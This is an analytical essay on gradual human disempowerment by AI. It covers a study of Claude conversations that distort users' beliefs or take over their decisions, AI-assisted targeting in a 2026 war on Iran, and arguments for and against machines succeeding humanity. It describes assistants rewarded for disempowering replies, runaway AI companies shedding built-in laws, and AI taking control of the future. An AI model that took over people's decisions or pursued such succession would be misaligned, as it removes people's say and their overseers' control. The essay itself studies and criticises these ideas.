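Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in individual lives. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person believes false things about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

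A conversation rarely shows what someone did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That would still be about 76,000 conversations a day, assuming a daily total of 100 million. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

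Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and apparently sent them with little or no change. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of users may have begun to submit ratings.

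Users gave more approval than average to conversations that could disempower them. A company that trains an assistant to please its users may therefore train it to take over their decisions, which weakens the hope that assistants will protect people's influence. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

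The study provides only indirect evidence about society as a whole, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through work. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent machines. If those teams win because they are faster but reflect human values less faithfully in their work, important decisions could drift away from what people want while people still appear to make them.

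### Human approval in the Iran war

Formal human approval of targets stayed in place during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps planners find targets. Defense One (2026) lists six stages in choosing and attacking targets, starting with a commander's request for options and ending with the orders for each unit. The stages in between include a database of possible targets and a lawyer's advice. Maven speeds up at least some of the six stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

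In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, says that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He adds that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's rate was at least one target every 86 seconds on average. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each decision, because several people can review targets at once and planners can prepare a list before a war starts.

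Staffing gives a better sense of how much human attention a target could get. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several years ago an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. Working around the clock on 1,000 targets, 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours of work a day, while 20 people could give it 29 minutes. These numbers illustrate the change in scale, and the teams in the Iran war may have been much larger.

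Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that such short review times make it harder to keep meaningful human control. He also thought leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. By July Cooper had reportedly told the government that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Maven did not need any aim of its own to help people do more of what they had chosen to measure.

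On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The cause is disputed, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the playground and separate entrances, but nobody had entered this in the main targeting database. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also claimed that Maven recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The retired general David Petraeus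 said he believed a person made the final decision.

Both accounts could be true, since someone can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a recommendation. Human choices before the war may also have contributed. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the school. Such disasters can also happen without AI. In 1988 an overworked American crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

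The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the military's Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to check intelligence. These changes may well prevent errors, but reviewers now rely on one AI system to check work that involved another.

People had more influence over the war than over individual targets. A president ordered it, and he and his vice-president later acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. As in the automated trading that Hayles studied, people who had little time to affect a single action could still respond to the actions as a whole. But according to Bloomberg's sources, officials planned to withhold the Minab findings until after the elections. If so, people in government, rather than AI, weakened the voters' influence.

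### Signs that human influence is falling

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Each measure could mislead if used alone.

| What to measure | Sign of falling influence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's and AI's shares of national output | labour's share keeps falling as AI's share rises | people may receive income in other ways |
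| Large company decisions and spending | AI systems make more of them without supervision | human approval may already be a formality |
| Widely read or watched works | AI systems make a growing share | people may still choose the subjects and values |
| Legislation | people increasingly need AI to understand it | many laws were already hard to understand |
| Votes and other democratic methods | they change policy less than they used to | a government may have good reasons to resist a demand |

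Counting approved decisions doesn't show how carefully people considered them, so human approval needs a separate test. In an exercise, an army could add sites that reviewers should reject to a list of targets, then record how many they caught and how long they took. Banks and hospitals could do the same with loans and diagnoses. If reviewers caught fewer of these planted errors as the machines improved, their approval would be becoming a weaker check, even if the total number of mistakes fell.

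The economic and political measures are most informative together. If labour's share of output fell sharply but elections still changed taxes, wars and the rules for AI, people would have kept their influence without being needed as workers. If governments instead became less responsive as more of their revenue came from machines, that would be strong evidence for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. Comparing countries that tax AI profits heavily with countries that still rely on wages would help separate this effect from ordinary political decline.

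## Would being succeeded by machines be a loss?

Some people would welcome machines taking over from humanity, a view the AI researcher Andrew Critch named successionism. *The ideology of successionism*, a critical essay on the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two versions. In control succession, machines decide how the future goes, though people may still live comfortably. In experiential succession, machines also replace people as the beings who have good or bad experiences.

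### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would displace it, and he welcomed the prospect. He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture has so far depended on human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he thought, culture can pass from one machine to the next and human genes will be "out of a job". Moravec also considered biological life wasteful, because most of what a person learns dies with them, even if their genes survive in their children.

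Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same process, in which culture no longer needs people, as a way for humanity to lose its influence. Moravec could welcome it because he regarded the machines as family. The publisher's description of his book *Robot* (1999) quotes him as saying that they will "share our goals and values". But a machine could absorb all of human culture without sharing human values, just as a historian can understand Aztec culture without wanting to practice human sacrifice.

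Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) describes a gentler transition. Robot companies do all the work, and taxes on them pay for "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Only humans can vote, and engineers build obedience to the law into the companies' minds. Anyone who wants to become much more than human has to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to settle in space, where they join companies that are no longer under human control. Competition there is fierce, and their neighbours are likely to use those who fall behind as raw material.

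Moravec considered freely growing superintelligence too dangerous for Earth, but his plan allows it in nearby space. He expected space to develop faster than Earth, and the runaway companies' built-in laws to fade as the companies rewrote themselves. He suggested that law-abiding companies might defend Earth, but their rivals would be stronger because neither taxes nor human customers had slowed them down. The pensioners' safety would depend on whether the weaker companies could still protect them or the stronger ones chose not to harm them.

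### Sutton, Land and inevitability

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, set out a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
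4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented with it. In the last three steps of his argument, he predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Only the first step is about whether anyone could intervene, and it falls well short of showing that nobody could. Countries had no common government in 1987 either, but they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and eventually every country joined. AI is far more valuable than those chemicals, which makes a similar agreement harder to reach but not impossible.

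Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to know which kinds of succession would be good. Sutton gave separate reasons for optimism. He said that understanding intelligence would fulfil a very old human ambition, and that the universe would move from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as plants and people, to things that someone has designed. He also thinks humanity's record is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

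The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". That doesn't follow, because we don't have to embrace something just because it is inevitable, as with the Sun eventually making Earth uninhabitable.

His point about design doesn't fit today's AI very well either. Engineers train these systems without being able to read their goals, so in this respect they are more like children than bridges. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want some change, but it doesn't support this one in particular. Patel compared the situation to Russia before the revolution, where someone could be sick of the tsar and still want to know what would replace him.

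Nick Land wrote in his 1994 essay *Meltdown* that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later argued on his blog *Xenosystems* that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would outcompete one devoted to anything else. On this view, intelligence needs no human purpose, and having one would be a handicap. A reader commenting on a review of *Xenosystems* makes a similar argument from observation, that curiosity grows with intelligence from mosquito to rat to chimp to human, and that the wish for more intelligence eventually grows too. But these are all evolved animals, whose curiosity helped them survive, and a machine need not follow the same pattern.

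A machine that loved gardens could also put off gardening and improve itself until it had beaten its rivals. Land could answer that the competition might never end, in which case the machine would never garden. That would be a good reply, but it only concerns what wins, and winning doesn't make an outcome good, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria show. To conclude that the outcome is good, one has to value intelligence regardless of whom it serves, and no fact about competition can show that intelligence has that value.

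| Argument | Does it show that succession will happen? | Does it show that nobody can stop it? | Does it show that it is good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture can continue without human genes (Moravec) | shows only that it could | no | no |
| Researchers will build superintelligence, which will gain power (Sutton) | yes, if the steps hold and nobody intervenes | no | no |
| No one speaks for all of humanity (Sutton) | no | shows that it would be hard | no |
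| Self-improving minds win (Land) | only if competition continues | no | no |
| The machines will share our values (Moravec) | no | no | partly, if true |

### What would make a successor worthy?

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast on the subject, would welcome succession only by a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1994. Faggella uses it for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to humanity as the one to determine the future. He requires it to be conscious and autopoietic, which means that it sustains itself and keeps developing new powers. A machine that felt nothing and made paperclips forever would meet neither requirement.

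Faggella ultimately values "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things persist and grow. He thinks that human love and happiness are a tiny part of what is possible. *The ideology of successionism* questions whether any such word can identify what matters. For example, one standard measure of complexity is highest for random noise, and entropy is highest for a thinly scattered gas, so maximising either would produce something worthless.

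A reader replied that potentia isn't a quantity to maximise. On this reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and he leaves open whether humans or AIs should run it. This avoids the absurd results but makes potentia harder to use, because anyone who prefers a successor over humanity must be able to tell that the successor has more of whatever matters.

The essay illustrates its point with a forest that someone offers to replace with plastic plants and drones, which would be greener and have more birdsong than the real thing. When the forest's admirer objects, the other person accuses them of clinging to the past. Another reader thought this was unfair and described a forest that would be better, with climbable trees as tall as redwoods, peaches and walnuts, mushrooms that glowed at night, and no mosquitoes. The reader would gladly see it replace many, though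 not all, poorer forests.

The second forest is better by standards that people who love forests already have, while the plastic one is better only on a short list of features. So we can improve on something we love without losing what we love about it. But the comparison is limited, because a person is there to enjoy either forest, and experiential succession would remove the person.

### A world with nobody in it

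Bostrom gave the best-known picture of a bad succession in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society far more complex than ours, full of economic and technical marvels, in which no one is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society without any malice, if unconscious programs did each job more cheaply than conscious minds and gradually replaced them.

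Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes machines that have no experiences. Two machine civilisations could prove the same theorems and build the same cities, and both would be superintelligent even if the machines in one felt delight and those in the other felt nothing. We therefore can't use the definition to judge whether succession would be good. The same is true of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and of Legg and Hutter's formula, because they concern only what a system can do.

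For some people, the answer depends on whether the machines are conscious. Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, sums up Rees's position in its subtitle, "If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness alone seems insufficient, since a conscious machine could be miserable or cruel, and even a happy one would not obviously be entitled to take anyone's place.

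Experts take the possibility of conscious machines seriously. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, who thought it very likely that computers could in principle have experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public, the median researcher gave a 70% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 60%. These are opinions about an unsolved problem. Improvements in how AI systems converse won't settle it, because a system trained on human writing could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any.

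### Does the person who merges still steer?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks people can merge with machines rather than be left behind by them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence that would transform the world by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers during the 2030s, and human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. He thinks the result would still be human civilisation, because the machines would have become part of us.

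If the added part did all the extra thinking, the original brain would do about a millionth of the total, equivalent to less than a tenth of a second of a whole day's thought. The brain could still be in control, because the part that does most of the thinking isn't always the part that sets the goals. For example, the hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, but it can drive a person to look for food even though the cortex is vastly larger.

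The hypothalamus has an advantage, however, because the cortex can't easily rewrite it. A machine part that understood the brain a million times better than the brain understood itself might learn to produce in the brain whatever wishes suited the machine. One could test for this by periodically disconnecting the machine part and asking the person whether they approved of what it had done. If they could no longer function well enough to answer, they would depend on it too much to control it.

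Kurzweil would probably reject the contrast between the person and the machine part. He regards a person as a pattern that persists while its material changes, and he argues that if doctors replaced a brain bit by bit, the person would not disappear at any point. But small changes can add up. If each upgrade altered a random 1% of what someone cared about, only about 37% of their original concerns would be untouched after a hundred upgrades. Ordinary lives change people as well, so the important question is what causes the changes. Someone who chooses each upgrade because they want to be wiser still has some say in what they become, but they lose much of that control if they upgrade only to avoid falling behind competitors, as Moravec's settlers in space do.

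Nicholas Agar attacks the last stage of Kurzweil's plan, in which people move entirely into machines, in *Humanity's End* (2010). Agar points out that we can't be certain that a machine copy would be conscious. If it isn't, uploading is death, and the copy will cheerfully report that everything went well. Let $p$ be the probability that the copy is conscious, $U$ the value of an uploaded life, and $S$ the value of staying biological with the best medicine available. Uploading has the higher expected value only if

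$$pU > S.$$

With $p = 0.9$, uploading is the better bet if an uploaded life would be more than about 11% better than the alternative, and Kurzweil expects it to be vastly better. The wager by itself therefore doesn't favour staying. Agar's case also depends on his claims that biological lives will improve too and that a radically enhanced life would be much less valuable to us than it sounds. The wager is stronger for humanity as a whole, because if everyone uploaded and the copies felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake, and the result would be Bostrom's empty world.

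### People with nothing they have to do

People might also survive without merging, in a world where machines do everything better. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that this goes well, with disease and poverty gone and machines that act in our interests. He first considers a world in which people no longer need to work but fill their time with other activities, then one in which many of those activities have lost their purpose too. There is little practical point in exercising if a pill keeps you just as fit, or in studying if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your brain. A robot might even look after children better than their parents could.

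Bostrom thinks a good life could still draw on five things: pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, purposes that people set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. Golfers, for example, set themselves the goal of getting a ball into a hole using only clubs, though nobody needs it there. Other people can give us purposes that are harder to dismiss. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for him.

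That answers the fear of having nothing to do better than it answers the fear of not mattering. The brother matters to his sister, but they may have no influence over what becomes of their civilisation. Even if life in Bostrom's utopia is comfortable, whether this would be bad for them depends on how much they value having a say.

Agar doubts that radical enhancement would restore what people had lost. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he favours moderate improvements but argues that what is valuable to us depends partly on human limits. A marathon interests us because we can imagine the effort it takes. If engineered runners finished it in a minute, most of what we admire in the race would be gone. He also fears that radical enhancement could cut people off from their earlier lives and attachments.

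Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* has a good reply to people who see no appeal in a posthuman life. People can't fully appreciate the values of minds greater than theirs, so failing to see the appeal is poor evidence that there is none. A small child, for example, can't see the point of a string quartet or a marriage. The comparison is limited, though, because a child usually grows up without losing every attachment, and a person who becomes posthuman might not. *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari, 2019) argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is a better state, and questions whether it would be. Agar's most useful question is who it would be better for.

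### Who is entitled to choose?

Some opponents of succession would refuse even a successor that was better in every way. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery likens our descendants' gradual change to our own evolution from apelike ancestors. She thinks replacement by AI would be more like chimps raising llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. In her analogy, the chimps would have lost something even if the llamas ran the world very well.

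A reader of *The ideology of successionism* objected that humans ten thousand years from now would be no more "us" than a machine civilisation would be, because both would probably have values very different from ours. No discovery about machines would settle this disagreement, because people can agree on all the facts and still differ over whether they care about their line of descent or about what their successors are like.

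In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit gives two arguments against succession that don't require any special attachment to our species. First, most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants machines to inherit it instead will probably have to use force or trickery. Second, nobody alive today has the right to decide on extinction for everyone who might live later. He adds that successionists often defend the claim that some succession might be good, then rely on the much stronger claim that the succession we are likely to get would be good.

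*The ideology of successionism* goes further and says that people may protect their place in the world without justifying it. One reader pointed out that if everyone may pursue their own goals without justification, AI companies are free to build successors and the successors are free to take over. Kulveit's version avoids this problem because it limits what anyone may impose on others. But the objection about force and trickery would not apply if people gradually and freely decided to leave the world to AI companions they loved instead of having children, a consequence some opponents of succession may dislike.

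Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, so it matters what people want. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted it never to be developed, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Replacement and extinction were among the top reasons for opposing it.

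In a Rasmussen survey, however, 41% of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI control of most public policy, while 49% opposed it, according to Sharyl Attkisson's *41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025). That is surprisingly high support for a form of control succession, though people fed up with politicians may tell a pollster they support something they wouldn't vote for. Neither survey asked whether people would let happier or wiser machines take humanity's place.

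Popular opposition would not persuade someone who thinks we should simply produce as much welfare as possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which Bostrom wrote with Carl Shulman, applies Robert Nozick's idea of a utility monster, a being that gains far more from resources than others lose by giving them up. Digital minds might be such beings, or they could be so numerous that giving them the resources would still produce more welfare. If the energy that supports ten billion people could support ten trillion equally happy machines, using it for the machines would produce a thousand times as much welfare. Nozick meant this kind of result as an objection to maximising welfare, and most people would see it that way.

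The two sides might not have to fight over the same resources. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a deal in which current values govern the region of space around us while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as they can. If people kept the whole Milky Way, they would give up almost nothing they could ever use, and the machines would still have billions of galaxies. The deal is attractive, but like Moravec's plan, it needs someone to enforce it against the machines, which would end up with nearly everything.

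### Facts about consciousness and differences in value

Finding out whether the machines were conscious would change some of these verdicts and leave others as they are.

| View | If the machines have good experiences | If they feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rees: make way for conscious machines | step aside | no reason to step aside |
| Faggella: a successor must be conscious and keep developing | could be worthy | not worthy |
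| Produce as much welfare as possible | a gain, if the total rises | a catastrophe, if no other conscious life remains |
| Land: intelligence needs no human purpose | no difference | no difference |
| Panickssery: our descendants should inherit the future | a loss | a loss |
| Kulveit: nobody may impose it | wrong if imposed | wrong if imposed, and worse |

Rees and Faggella could change their minds about a particular machine if scientists learned how to detect experience. Land and Panickssery would have no reason to change theirs and would still disagree with each other. Kulveit's objection depends mostly on consent, but consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to, which they can't while machine consciousness is not understood.

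This uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who wants a good succession. Suppose worthy successors could flourish for a billion years. A thousand years spent learning about consciousness and becoming wiser would take up only a millionth of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an empty world by more than one in a million. People alive now would miss whatever only a successor could give them, but machines can help cure diseases without replacing humanity. Sutton's best answer would be that no one can make everyone wait. If he is right, people who care about the outcome should spend less time asking whether to have successors and more time asking what the first ones will be like.
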